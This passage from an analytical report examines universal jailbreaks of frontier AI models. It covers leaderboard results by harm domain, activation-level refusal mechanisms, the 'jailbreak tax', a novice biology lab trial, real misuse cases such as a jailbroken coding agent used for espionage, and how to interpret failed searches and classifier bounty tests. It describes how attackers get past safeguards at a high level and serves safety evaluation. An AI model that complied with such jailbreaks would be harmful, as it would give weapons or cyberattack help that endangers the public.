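| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

Biology is the only domain in which all four companies rejected most requests in advance, and the only one in which the random search found no universal jailbreak on any model. Across all domains, the search found no universal jailbreak in the nine combinations of model and domain where the company rejected at least 80% of plain requests. It found at least one in eight of the other 11 combinations, where the company rejected less than 40%.

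The remaining three combinations paired GPT-5.6 Sol with chemical weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, and explosives. OpenAI rejected few of these requests in advance, yet no attack was universal, so other safeguards can evidently also stop a reusable attack. Sol may have refused the requests, as it was trained to, or OpenAI may have caught the answers with checks that run after the model starts writing, which the measure of advance rejection leaves out.

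Partial blocking seems to achieve much less. xAI rejected 39% of plain chemical requests to Grok 4.5, yet chemical weapons still had the lowest modelled cost to jailbreak of any domain. A classifier that recognises a plain request may miss the same request inside a jailbreak, so these percentages probably overstate how much blocking an attacker would face.

A comparison of two versions of Grok comes closest to a before-and-after test. With expert guidance, Timm and colleagues found ten attacks that were universal in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, and the random search found more of them overall. xAI most likely added or strengthened a safeguard specific to biology, since a general improvement in refusals should have improved the other domains too.

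The researchers tested Grok 4.3 about two weeks earlier, with a lower limit on answer length. They saw signs of truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases at that limit, so the difference in length limits is unlikely to explain the result.

Uneven protection also matters because, as FAR.AI warns, someone whose request one model refuses can try another. Someone who couldn't get help with a cyberattack from Sol could have turned to Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. But in biology, someone relying on the random search would have found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

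### Shared features behind refusal

In domains without their own classifiers, the main barrier is the model's trained refusal, and there is evidence that refusals on different subjects rely partly on the same mechanism. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Such a model may refuse a harmful request in plain text but comply when the user adds an image.

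The researchers recorded the model's activations for harmful requests that it refused and for harmful requests that it answered. Each request can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Wei and colleagues found the centre of the refused points and the centre of the answered ones, and called the line from the first to the second the "jailbreak direction". They then measured how far an added image moved a request in that direction, and built a defence that cancels the movement:

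corrected activations = original activations − (distance moved along the direction × the direction)

If a model had a separate refusal mechanism for each subject, a direction calculated from one subject should give little protection in the others. Wei and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, using five categories of harm: animal harm, financial harm, privacy violations, self-harm and violence. For each category, they calculated a direction from 50 answered and 50 refused requests, then used it to defend the model in the other four.

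Without the defence, the attack success rate was between 76.7% and 92%, depending on the category. With a direction taken from another category, it fell to between 3.8% and 25.4%. On average, these directions were at most 1.8 percentage points worse than the researchers' standard direction, which was not restricted to one category. Financial harm was the hardest category to defend with either kind of direction.

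Wei and colleagues tested whether the jailbreak direction influences what the model does or only separates refused requests from answered ones. They changed the activations while leaving the request and image alone. On their main dataset, cancelling the movement along the jailbreak direction cut the success rate from 84.9% to 12.4%, while cancelling the same amount of movement in a random direction left it at 84.2%. When they instead pushed the activations for refused requests along the jailbreak direction, the model answered between 67.7% and 80.1% of them, depending on the strength of the push. A push of the same size in a random direction worked on at most 1.6%.

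These experiments are good evidence that, in this model, one internal feature helps control refusal across several kinds of harm. They also suggest how a jailbreak can work without hiding the subject of a request. Many of the harmful answers included warnings about danger or illegality, and the model's activations for harmful requests it answered remained distinct from those for harmless requests. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model still detects the harm but fails to refuse. An attack that disrupts the step between detection and refusal would not depend much on the request's subject.

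One of FAR.AI's checks fits this account. Timm and colleagues asked each model to judge whether the 360 requests were harmful, without asking it to fulfil them. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled all 360 as harmful and Grok 4.5 labelled 359, yet hundreds of jailbreaks got the two models to answer most of the requests in at least one domain. The check is less informative for biology, because the researchers also counted blocked questions as "harmful" verdicts.

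*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) reports that small open models trained to comply with one category of harmful request generally complied with other categories too. But refusal may depend on more than one feature, since the paper cites other work in which it involved several directions, some independent of one another. This would help explain why, in FAR.AI's results, some techniques raised success rates in every domain on both vulnerable models, while others did so only in some domains.

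### What small open models can and cannot show

Researchers use small open models because they can read and change their activations. Outsiders can't do that with Fable 5 or Grok 4.5, so they can observe that a jailbreak works in four domains but can't directly test why. Some findings hold for more than one small model. Wei and colleagues found the same separation between refused, answered and harmless requests in three models, the largest with 19 billion parameters, but tested transfer between categories on only one.

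That model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, is easy to jailbreak by current standards. Wei and colleagues gave the same kind of image and text to Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model of similar size. Without any added defence, it produced harmful answers to 2.4% of the main dataset's requests, compared with 84.9% for LLaVA. Better safety training may strengthen the same shared feature, or it may make refusal depend on more features, in which case a jailbreak would spread less easily. The published tests don't distinguish between these possibilities.

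None of the five harm categories that Wei and colleagues tested covered biological weapons or cyberattacks. Their jailbreaks also relied on images, whereas most of FAR.AI's attacks used text. They capped each answer at 128 tokens, roughly a short paragraph, and counted it as harmful if at least two of three automated checks flagged it. This method can show whether a model refused, but it is weak evidence of whether the model gave usable help with a complicated task.

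A small model on a researcher's computer has no classifiers or account monitoring around it. Experiments on it can help explain why one jailbreak works across different kinds of harm, but they can't show where it would stop working on a commercial system.

A provider could test the explanation on its own model by running the same jailbreaks with its domain classifiers on and off. OpenAI already runs some of its robustness tests with the production classifiers off. Suppose a jailbreak has high coverage in cyber and almost none in biology while the classifiers are on. If its biology coverage rises to a similar level with them off, the model's refusals probably share a mechanism, and the classifiers were providing most of the protection in biology. If it stays low, the model's own training must be blocking biology requests separately, and results from small models would be a poor guide to that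 system.

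## From harmful answers to real-world harm

A jailbreak that works in every harm domain gets a model to help, but that help doesn't necessarily cause real-world harm. For that to happen, the answer usually has to be correct and complete, and the user has to understand it and carry it out. The answer also has to be better than what the user could have found elsewhere, or the harm might have happened without the model.

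### The links between an answer and an injury

A universal jailbreak affects some of these links more than others:

| Link | How it can fail | What a universal jailbreak changes |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | The model makes a mistake that the user doesn't notice | It may make mistakes more common |
| It is complete | The answer leaves out something essential | The user can ask for what is missing |
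| The user understands it | The answer assumes knowledge the user lacks | The user can ask for explanations |
| The user carries it out | The user lacks skill, materials, money or time, or the police intervene | Very little, unless the model can do the work itself |
| It beats the alternatives | A book, search engine or unprotected model offers the same help | Nothing |

The main advantage over a narrow jailbreak is that the user can keep asking follow-up questions.

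A simple formula combines the links:

additional chance of harm = (correct × complete × understood × carried out) − chance of success without the model

Each term in the brackets is the probability that one link holds, given that the earlier ones did. With invented values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the chance of success is 7.2%. If the same person would have had a 6% chance without the model, the jailbreak adds 1.2 percentage points. If the jailbreak also makes correct answers 10% rarer, the chance of success falls to about 6.5% and the jailbreak adds only 0.5 points, a 60% smaller gain. But if the person would have had only a 1% chance without the model, the same loss of accuracy shrinks the gain by just 12%. Worse answers therefore remove a larger share of the added risk when the person's alternatives are nearly as good as the model.

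The formula leaves out the risk of getting caught, which a model can also change. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, points out that AI could make plotters harder to detect, either by advising them on secrecy or by reducing their need to contact other people. A plotter who consults a chatbot instead of an accomplice gives the police one fewer potential informant, even if the chatbot's technical advice is no better than a book's.

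### Does jailbreaking make the answers worse?

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a model loses when someone jailbreaks it. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and a formula:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

Few people are qualified to judge whether a weapon design would work, so the researchers used questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics problems and multiple-choice biosecurity questions, then jailbroke the models and checked their answers. They excluded any question the model still refused, so answer quality was measured separately from the attack's success rate.

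The tax varied widely among the eight attack methods tested. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under the most damaging attack, it lost 91% of that accuracy, leaving about 8% of its answers correct. The largest loss in any of the mathematics tests was 92%. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, and an attack's success rate did not predict its tax.

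In a more realistic test, the researchers reworded mathematics problems to sound dangerous, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training would make it refuse them. Some attacks got answers in over 99% of cases, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. When the researchers compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, the largest generally lost as much accuracy as the smaller ones, and they concluded that greater capability does not reduce this loss.

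A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. The team tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mainly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it was free to reason for as long as it could.

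Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that Zhu and colleagues consider the best universal jailbreak against deployed safeguards, reduced accuracy even less. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy at that setting. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology prompts, the attack evaded Anthropic's classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Versions that were better at evading the classifier did not reduce accuracy more.

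The two teams meant different things by "a more capable model". Nikolić and colleagues compared different sizes of one 2024 model, while Zhu and colleagues compared models from different generations as well as different sizes. The weaker Claude models often failed because they couldn't understand a disguised question, which was less of a problem for the stronger ones.

Scoring probably explains less of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues calculated accuracy over every question, so a refusal would count as a wrong answer and make the jailbreak tax look larger. But they also tried ten ways of prompting the model for each jailbreak and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might, which makes the tax look smaller.

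But a capable model can still have a high jailbreak tax. By the same formula, the drops in accuracy that Cunningham and colleagues measured on Claude Opus 4 amount to taxes of 34% and 56%. Both sides of the dispute, though, found some jailbreaks that barely reduce accuracy, and an attacker has no reason to use an average one instead. AISI also reports that its universal jailbreaks extract information nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on degraded answers in a safety case, which seems right for single questions.

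The effect on long projects is less certain. Averaged over all the models, the loss in performance was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without trained refusals fell by 40% on average under a selection of the jailbreaks.

Small losses in accuracy also compound over many answers. If a model normally gives a correct answer 90% of the time, it has a 12% chance of getting all 20 of 20 independent answers right. A 7.7% tax cuts that chance to about 2.4%, while a 2% tax leaves it at about 8%. An attacker who can recognise mistakes and ask again would lose much less. The Claude tests were multiple-choice, and choosing the right option is easier than writing a workable plan.

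### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Correct advice may still be useless to someone who can't follow it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. The trial used a kind of virus common in gene therapy.

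The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the AI group had roughly the same access a person would get from a jailbreak that defeated the classifiers without making the models' answers less accurate. The comparison with the internet group also tested whether the models were better than using the internet.

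The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance could produce (P = 0.759).

The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059). The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

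After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most plausible reading, but the interval is also consistent with no benefit.

There was more than one obstacle between the models' answers and success in the lab. On the DNA assembly task, the answers themselves were a problem, because the models frequently suggested the wrong sequences and materials. On other tasks, the difficulty seems to have been practical. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. People who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells.

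The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse, so more skilled users might have got more help.

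In other respects, participants in the trial had an easier job than a real attacker would. They did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project.

The models are also old. The AI group began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of what the most advanced AI can do. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

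### Later findings in biology and cybersecurity

AISI's trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives more worrying evidence about biology. In one study, people without relevant expertise tried to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The group with AI had odds of writing a feasible protocol 4.7 times those of the group with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

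Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the 4.7 times higher odds as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probabilities. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 34% of the AI group had, or 3.4 times the share. If half of the internet group had, the AI group's share would be about 82%. The result also covers only whether participants could write a feasible protocol, not whether they could carry it out. AISI tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check its scoring method.

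This is compatible with the trial by Hong and colleagues, because AI may help beginners plan an experiment much more than it helps them perform one. But AISI also says that novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It has not published the numbers, and the heavier users may have succeeded because they were more determined. Hong and colleagues checked for this relationship in one task and did not find it.

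The practical gap may narrow as models get better at interpreting photographs of experiments. According to AISI, a model first outperformed human experts at image-based troubleshooting in mid-2025, around the time of the trial.

In cybersecurity, the user's own skill matters less because the model can run commands and write software itself. AISI found that the best models completed under 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and about half two years later. In 2025, it tested the first model to finish any task that normally requires more than ten years of experience. Models still had trouble with multi-stage attacks on a simulated network.

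Those results already look dated, since GPT-6 Astra completed 92% of exploit requests in OpenAI's tests of vetted access. The tests are not comparable and none of them measures uplift, but they show that a jailbreak in this domain can give access to a model that does the work itself as well as giving advice.

### Cases of misuse

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers jailbroke Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. They broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI performed 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

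In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic states that the attackers jailbroke Claude by concealing the purpose of the work. Neither document describes the jailbreak as universal. The deception worked across several stages of an attack and many targets, so the attackers apparently did not need a new jailbreak for each request. But the individual requests looked legitimate. Anthropic does not report whether the deception would have worked on openly malicious ones, so the jailbreak's coverage of harmful cyber requests is unknown.

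Incorrect answers slowed the operation but did not stop it. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic does not say whether the jailbreak made these errors more common.

The gain from using AI is also hard to measure. The attackers had money and expertise and relied mostly on standard open-source tools, so they might have broken into some of the same organisations anyway. Claude added speed and scale. The volume of activity also helped Anthropic detect the attackers, and Anthropic banned their accounts as it found them.

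In 2025 and 2026, Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria. They told her that fighters had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots to plan attacks, maintain weapons and design explosive devices, according to her July 2026 report. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* adds that the Islamic State group has reportedly offered jailbreak training since 2023, including to Boko Haram commanders.

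By these accounts, Boko Haram used jailbreaks, but it is unknown whether any of them was universal. A technique that trainers can teach to commanders is probably reusable to some extent, but ADF Magazine quotes the report as saying only that users got round "some safeguards". Without the prompts and answers, nobody can calculate how many kinds of request a technique unlocked. The interviewees were last involved with the insurgency in 2024, according to the magazine. That was before Anthropic's 2025 paper on constitutional classifiers, and the same techniques might fail against today's better-defended systems.

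Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* reviewed the 93-page report and found no platform records or forensic evidence confirming that the group used these systems. Juelich cautions that her study cannot determine whether AI made Boko Haram more effective. According to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), one former fighter told her, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Interviews are a poor test of that belief because they exclude fighters who died following bad advice.

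In a statement carried by HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich calls for tests that imitate trained groups whose members share methods and switch accounts. Her recommendation is sound even if the size of the benefit is uncertain, because such groups could reuse one jailbreak far more than a person working alone.

Some attackers who consulted a chatbot may not have needed a jailbreak. On 1 January 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. Police said that the driver, a US soldier who died at the scene, had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had provided information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity. Neither account described a jailbreak, so there is no basis for saying that he used a universal one.

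A school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 is even less connected to dangerous technical help. DW reports that the 16-year-old attacker used ChatGPT to write a manifesto.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The terrorism cases fit that forecast better than the espionage campaign does. But they are a small and biased sample, because providers can discover misuse only on their own systems and a careful attacker may never appear in a report.

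### The argument that help is available elsewhere

If a person can get the same help from a search engine or an open-weight model, jailbreaking a better-protected model makes little difference. The Las Vegas case supports this argument, if OpenAI's account is right. The main result of the laboratory trial also supports it, since people with only the internet did about as well as people with AI.

Open-weight models strengthen the argument, since users can cheaply remove their safeguards. In late 2025, AISI estimated that they were four to eight months behind the best closed models, depending on the measure. On that evidence, an attacker refused by a leading model could run a similarly capable open-weight model themselves within a year.

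The reply is that the leading models can do things that the alternatives cannot do yet. To see when this matters, imagine that a single number measures capability. Let F be the capability of the best protected model, O that of the best open-weight model, and t the jailbreak tax. A harmful project requires capability T. A jailbreak gives the attacker something new only if:

O < T ≤ F × (1 − t)

Suppose F is 80 and O is 60. With a tax of 7.7%, the jailbroken model has a capability of about 74, so the jailbreak matters for projects that require a capability between 60 and 74. With a tax of 33.1%, its capability falls to about 54, and the attacker would do better with the open-weight model. Whether jailbreaking a leading model is worth the trouble therefore depends on the size of the jailbreak tax, which is disputed.

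The results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that it can be. On four of their five benchmarks, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning came within a few percentage points of an unjailbroken Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released about three months earlier. A model set back three months by the tax would still be ahead of an open-weight model four to eight months behind. This comparison is rough, and it favours the jailbroken model because Opus 4.5 did not have the same extended reasoning.

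AISI also suggests that open models may lag further behind closed models on long agentic tasks than on ordinary benchmarks. If so, a jailbroken closed model would have the greatest advantage over an open model in long projects, where a universal jailbreak is also most useful.

Even successful safeguards only delay access to a given capability, because open-weight models eventually catch up. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", and it has little value unless defenders use it to prepare before the capability becomes cheap and widespread. A few months may be enough to fix a known software flaw but not to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

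The alternatives also weaken the case for safeguards more in some harm domains than in others. An old open-weight model may already be good enough for a scammer, so a universal jailbreak for fraud on the latest model adds little. For cyberattacks, a few months' lead could matter a great deal if only the newest models can find a particular flaw.

Attackers may also care about privacy as much as capability. An attacker who fears account monitoring may choose a weaker model that runs on their own computer, and better safeguards on hosted systems would not stop that person.

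## What a failed search for universal jailbreaks shows

Developers often announce that testers searched a new model for universal jailbreaks and found none. This may mean that none exists, or that the testers stopped too soon, lacked the right skills, or found an attack that fell just short of the definition. To judge such a result, a reader has to estimate how likely the search was to find a universal jailbreak if one existed.

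### Zero successes in 1,000 draws

FAR.AI's random search is the easiest case to analyze because a program assembled the attacks at random. None of its 1,000 attacks was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If a share p of all the attacks the program could have assembled were universal on one of these models, the chance that 1,000 independent draws would all miss them is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.3%.

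We can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks are universal on that model. This figure comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n after n tries without a success.

That limit still leaves room for 30 universal jailbreaks among 10,000 attacks, and an attacker drawing at random would find one after about 333 tries on average. If universal jailbreaks are rarer than that, a search of this size will often miss them:

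| True share of universal attacks | Number among 10,000 attacks | Chance that 1,000 draws find none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.004% |
| 0.3% | 30 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 90% |

The search is therefore strong evidence that universal jailbreaks are much rarer on these two models than on Grok 4.5, where 6.3% of the random attacks qualified. But it provides almost no evidence about whether a few exist. FAR.AI would have to draw about 30,000 attacks to lower the limit to 0.01%.

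The limit also applies only to the pool the program drew from, which consisted of static attacks built from a collection of known techniques. It doesn't cover adaptive attacks, because the pool contained none, and drawing more attacks from the same pool wouldn't change that. It doesn't cover the 500 attacks that FAR.AI's red-teamer chose either, because they were not sampled at random. It counts only attacks that the graders would have recognised as universal, and those graders missed nearly a quarter of real successes.

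In the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, FAR.AI acknowledges that a model can meet its minimum standard for safeguards and still not be secure. FAR.AI also says there that Fable 5 and Sol "did not fail once", but this is true only of the attacks it tried.

What testers have found in other systems matters too. By late 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and OpenAI, in its system card for GPT-5.6, considers it likely that some exist for any model. Let b be the probability, before the search, that a system has a universal jailbreak, and let s be the chance that the search would find one if it existed. After a failed search, the probability becomes:

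b(1 − s) / (b(1 − s) + 1 − b)

With b at 90% and s at 50%, a failed search lowers the probability only to 82%. With s at 95%, it falls to 31%.

Nobody knows s for a well-defended system, but testers can get some idea of it by running the same search on a system with known weaknesses. FAR.AI's search passes this check because it found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, but a method that finds common weaknesses may still miss rare ones.

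### Anthropic's classifier tests

Human testers can change their approach during a test, so their failures are evidence about adaptive attacks as well. Sharma and colleagues ran the best-known test with human attackers. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. The company trains these classifiers from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. About 183 people actively took part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten set questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

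The participants had some advantages over real attackers. The researchers described the system's design to them and, for most of the programme, let them resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

Even so, none of the 113 reports they submitted got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Nine got more than six answers that met that standard. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, none got more than five.

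Even these partial successes may overstate how much help the participants got. In many of the highest-scoring reports, participants had reworded the question until it looked harmless, or had drawn out very long answers that scored points because of their length. The researchers concluded that participants had mostly exploited the scoring rather than defeated the classifiers.

One reported jailbreak did seem to succeed on all ten questions. The researchers traced its success to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, so they did not count it against the classifier. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a test of a finished product should count such a case as a failure, because an attacker receives the same text whichever component is at fault.

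The larger problem is that the version people attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. A later version in the same paper, which guarded against chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computing costs by 23.7%. It blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers, but those attempts were automated, and no human red-teamers had targeted that version. The paper therefore does not show that one system could be both usable and able to withstand thousands of hours of human attack.

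Anthropic later ran a week-long public test in February 2025, in which anyone could try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got it to answer all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

Cunningham and colleagues then tested four versions of the classifiers in similar bounty programmes, each with eight target questions. The previous-generation system checks the user's input and the model's output separately, while the exchange classifier reads them together. The two-stage system screens everything with a small classifier and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The production system's first check is a probe, a calculation that needs very little compute and uses activations the model has already produced.

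| System | Attempts | Attacks answering at least six questions | Attacks answering all eight | Refusals in real traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The fall in cost is impressive, and the production system refuses few enough requests to be practical. The evidence that it is also the hardest to jailbreak is weaker, because it was tested with the fewest attempts. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. If the production system were no better, the 198,000 attempts on it would turn up 1.1 on average, and Anthropic would still have had about a 32% chance of reporting none.

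The count of less complete attacks is slightly stronger evidence for the production system. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found 3.7 such attacks on average, and would have found one or none only about 12% of the time. Both calculations unrealistically assume that attempts are independent and that every group of testers is equally skilled. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments partway through the series.

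Other evidence does favour the newer design. In an automated test on about 7,000 exchanges recorded from human red-teamers, a probe combined with a classifier missed fewer attacks than either did alone.

The results for the two-stage system show the risk of relying on a bounty programme. Participants made 569,000 attempts on this system, nearly three times as many as on the production system, and found no attack that got it to answer all eight questions. But expert red-teamers working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with considerable effort and automated tools, as Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote.

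Requiring all eight answers also makes universal jailbreaks easy to miss. A jailbreak that works on 90% of the questions in a domain would work on all eight randomly chosen questions only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). The most serious attack on the production system, which took 30 hours to find, worked on six or seven, enough to count as universal under the paper's looser written definition.

### Timing the experts

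A developer can measure how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, rather than try to establish whether one exists. AISI took this approach with two leading models released six months apart. Its experts needed ten minutes to find a jailbreak for the earlier model and seven hours for the later one, a 40-fold increase. Both attacks were aimed at biological misuse and worked about equally well.

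The time testers take to break a system is a useful measure because it can distinguish between two systems that have both been broken, which a count of failures can't do. It also relates directly to the aim of safeguards, which is to make an attacker give up.

But the two times AISI reported measure different kinds of work. The expert found and applied an already public weakness in the earlier model, while the team had to develop a new attack for the later one. If somebody published that attack, the next person might need only minutes, even though the model hadn't changed. Expert time therefore depends on what attackers already know as well as on the system, and a figure from last year may no longer hold.

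Attackers' skills also change between tests. Davies notes that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve. If AISI's team had become more skilled by the later test, the real improvement in the safeguards was larger than 40-fold.

Each time also comes from a single search, so the gap may partly reflect chance. If a search had the same small chance of success in every minute, two equally strong systems would produce a gap of 40-fold or more, in one direction or the other, about 5% of the time. Experts' search times probably vary less than that, and the need for a new attack suggests a real improvement. But the size of the improvement remains very uncertain, and measuring it precisely would take several independent teams.

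Total hours are harder to interpret than one expert's time. Sharma and colleagues estimate that their participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated this estimate with the participants' own reports, which may have been too high. At 4,720 hours, the average active participant spent only about 26. The universal jailbreak that testers found in the exchange classifier took 100 hours. If an attack takes one person 100 hours of accumulated learning, participants who each stop after 30 may never find it, however many of them there are.

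In its summary of the results, the UK AI Security Institute warns against treating these times as a measure of danger, because a model may comply with a request and still give information that is wrong or that a novice can't use.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: none found and several found

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its own tests, often within hours. OpenAI, which worked with AISI on the safeguards, published this result. Some of the jailbreaks kept working through long agentic tasks, including finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they did not appear to lower the model's performance on public benchmarks.

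Both results can be right because FAR.AI used static attacks and an ordinary customer's access, while AISI's experts revised their attacks in response to what happened. They also had help that no real attacker would get. OpenAI let them read the reasoning of the model that screens for harmful content, gave them the exact wording of its policy, and showed them the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. An outsider with the same skills would probably have needed longer.

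Timing may also explain part of the difference. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported by launch, so FAR.AI probably attacked a system that no longer had those weaknesses. AISI nevertheless expects further testing to uncover similar ones.

OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, a common type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can each take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made changes. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the system, starting on 3 June 2026,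 and OpenAI says that before launch it mitigated everything they found.

Sol's monitors were weaker in cyber, the domain where AISI succeeded, than in biology. On difficult examples that OpenAI selected, they caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber content and 94.8% of high-risk biology content.

Together, FAR.AI's and AISI's results suggest that low-effort attacks built from public techniques didn't work on Sol, but a skilled team with inside information could still get past its safeguards. Either result alone could mislead, since FAR.AI's might suggest that Sol was secure and AISI's that its safeguards were useless. It is unknown how a skilled team without inside information would have done.

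### Claude Fable 5 before and after launch

In June 2026, Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5. That claim applied only to very broad bypasses and did not rule out narrower ones. Within days of the model's launch, the US government suspended access to it over a narrower jailbreak.

FAR.AI's later result is useful because it comes from outside the company and covers five domains. The result makes it much less likely that combining public techniques would have jailbroken Fable 5. But static attacks can't confirm a claim about what determined experts were unable to do.

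*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a reporting scheme that Anthropic has since opened for cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. This should make a continued absence of reports more informative. However, Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, so skilled people have less reason to spend a hundred hours looking.

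### Jailbreaks that never become public

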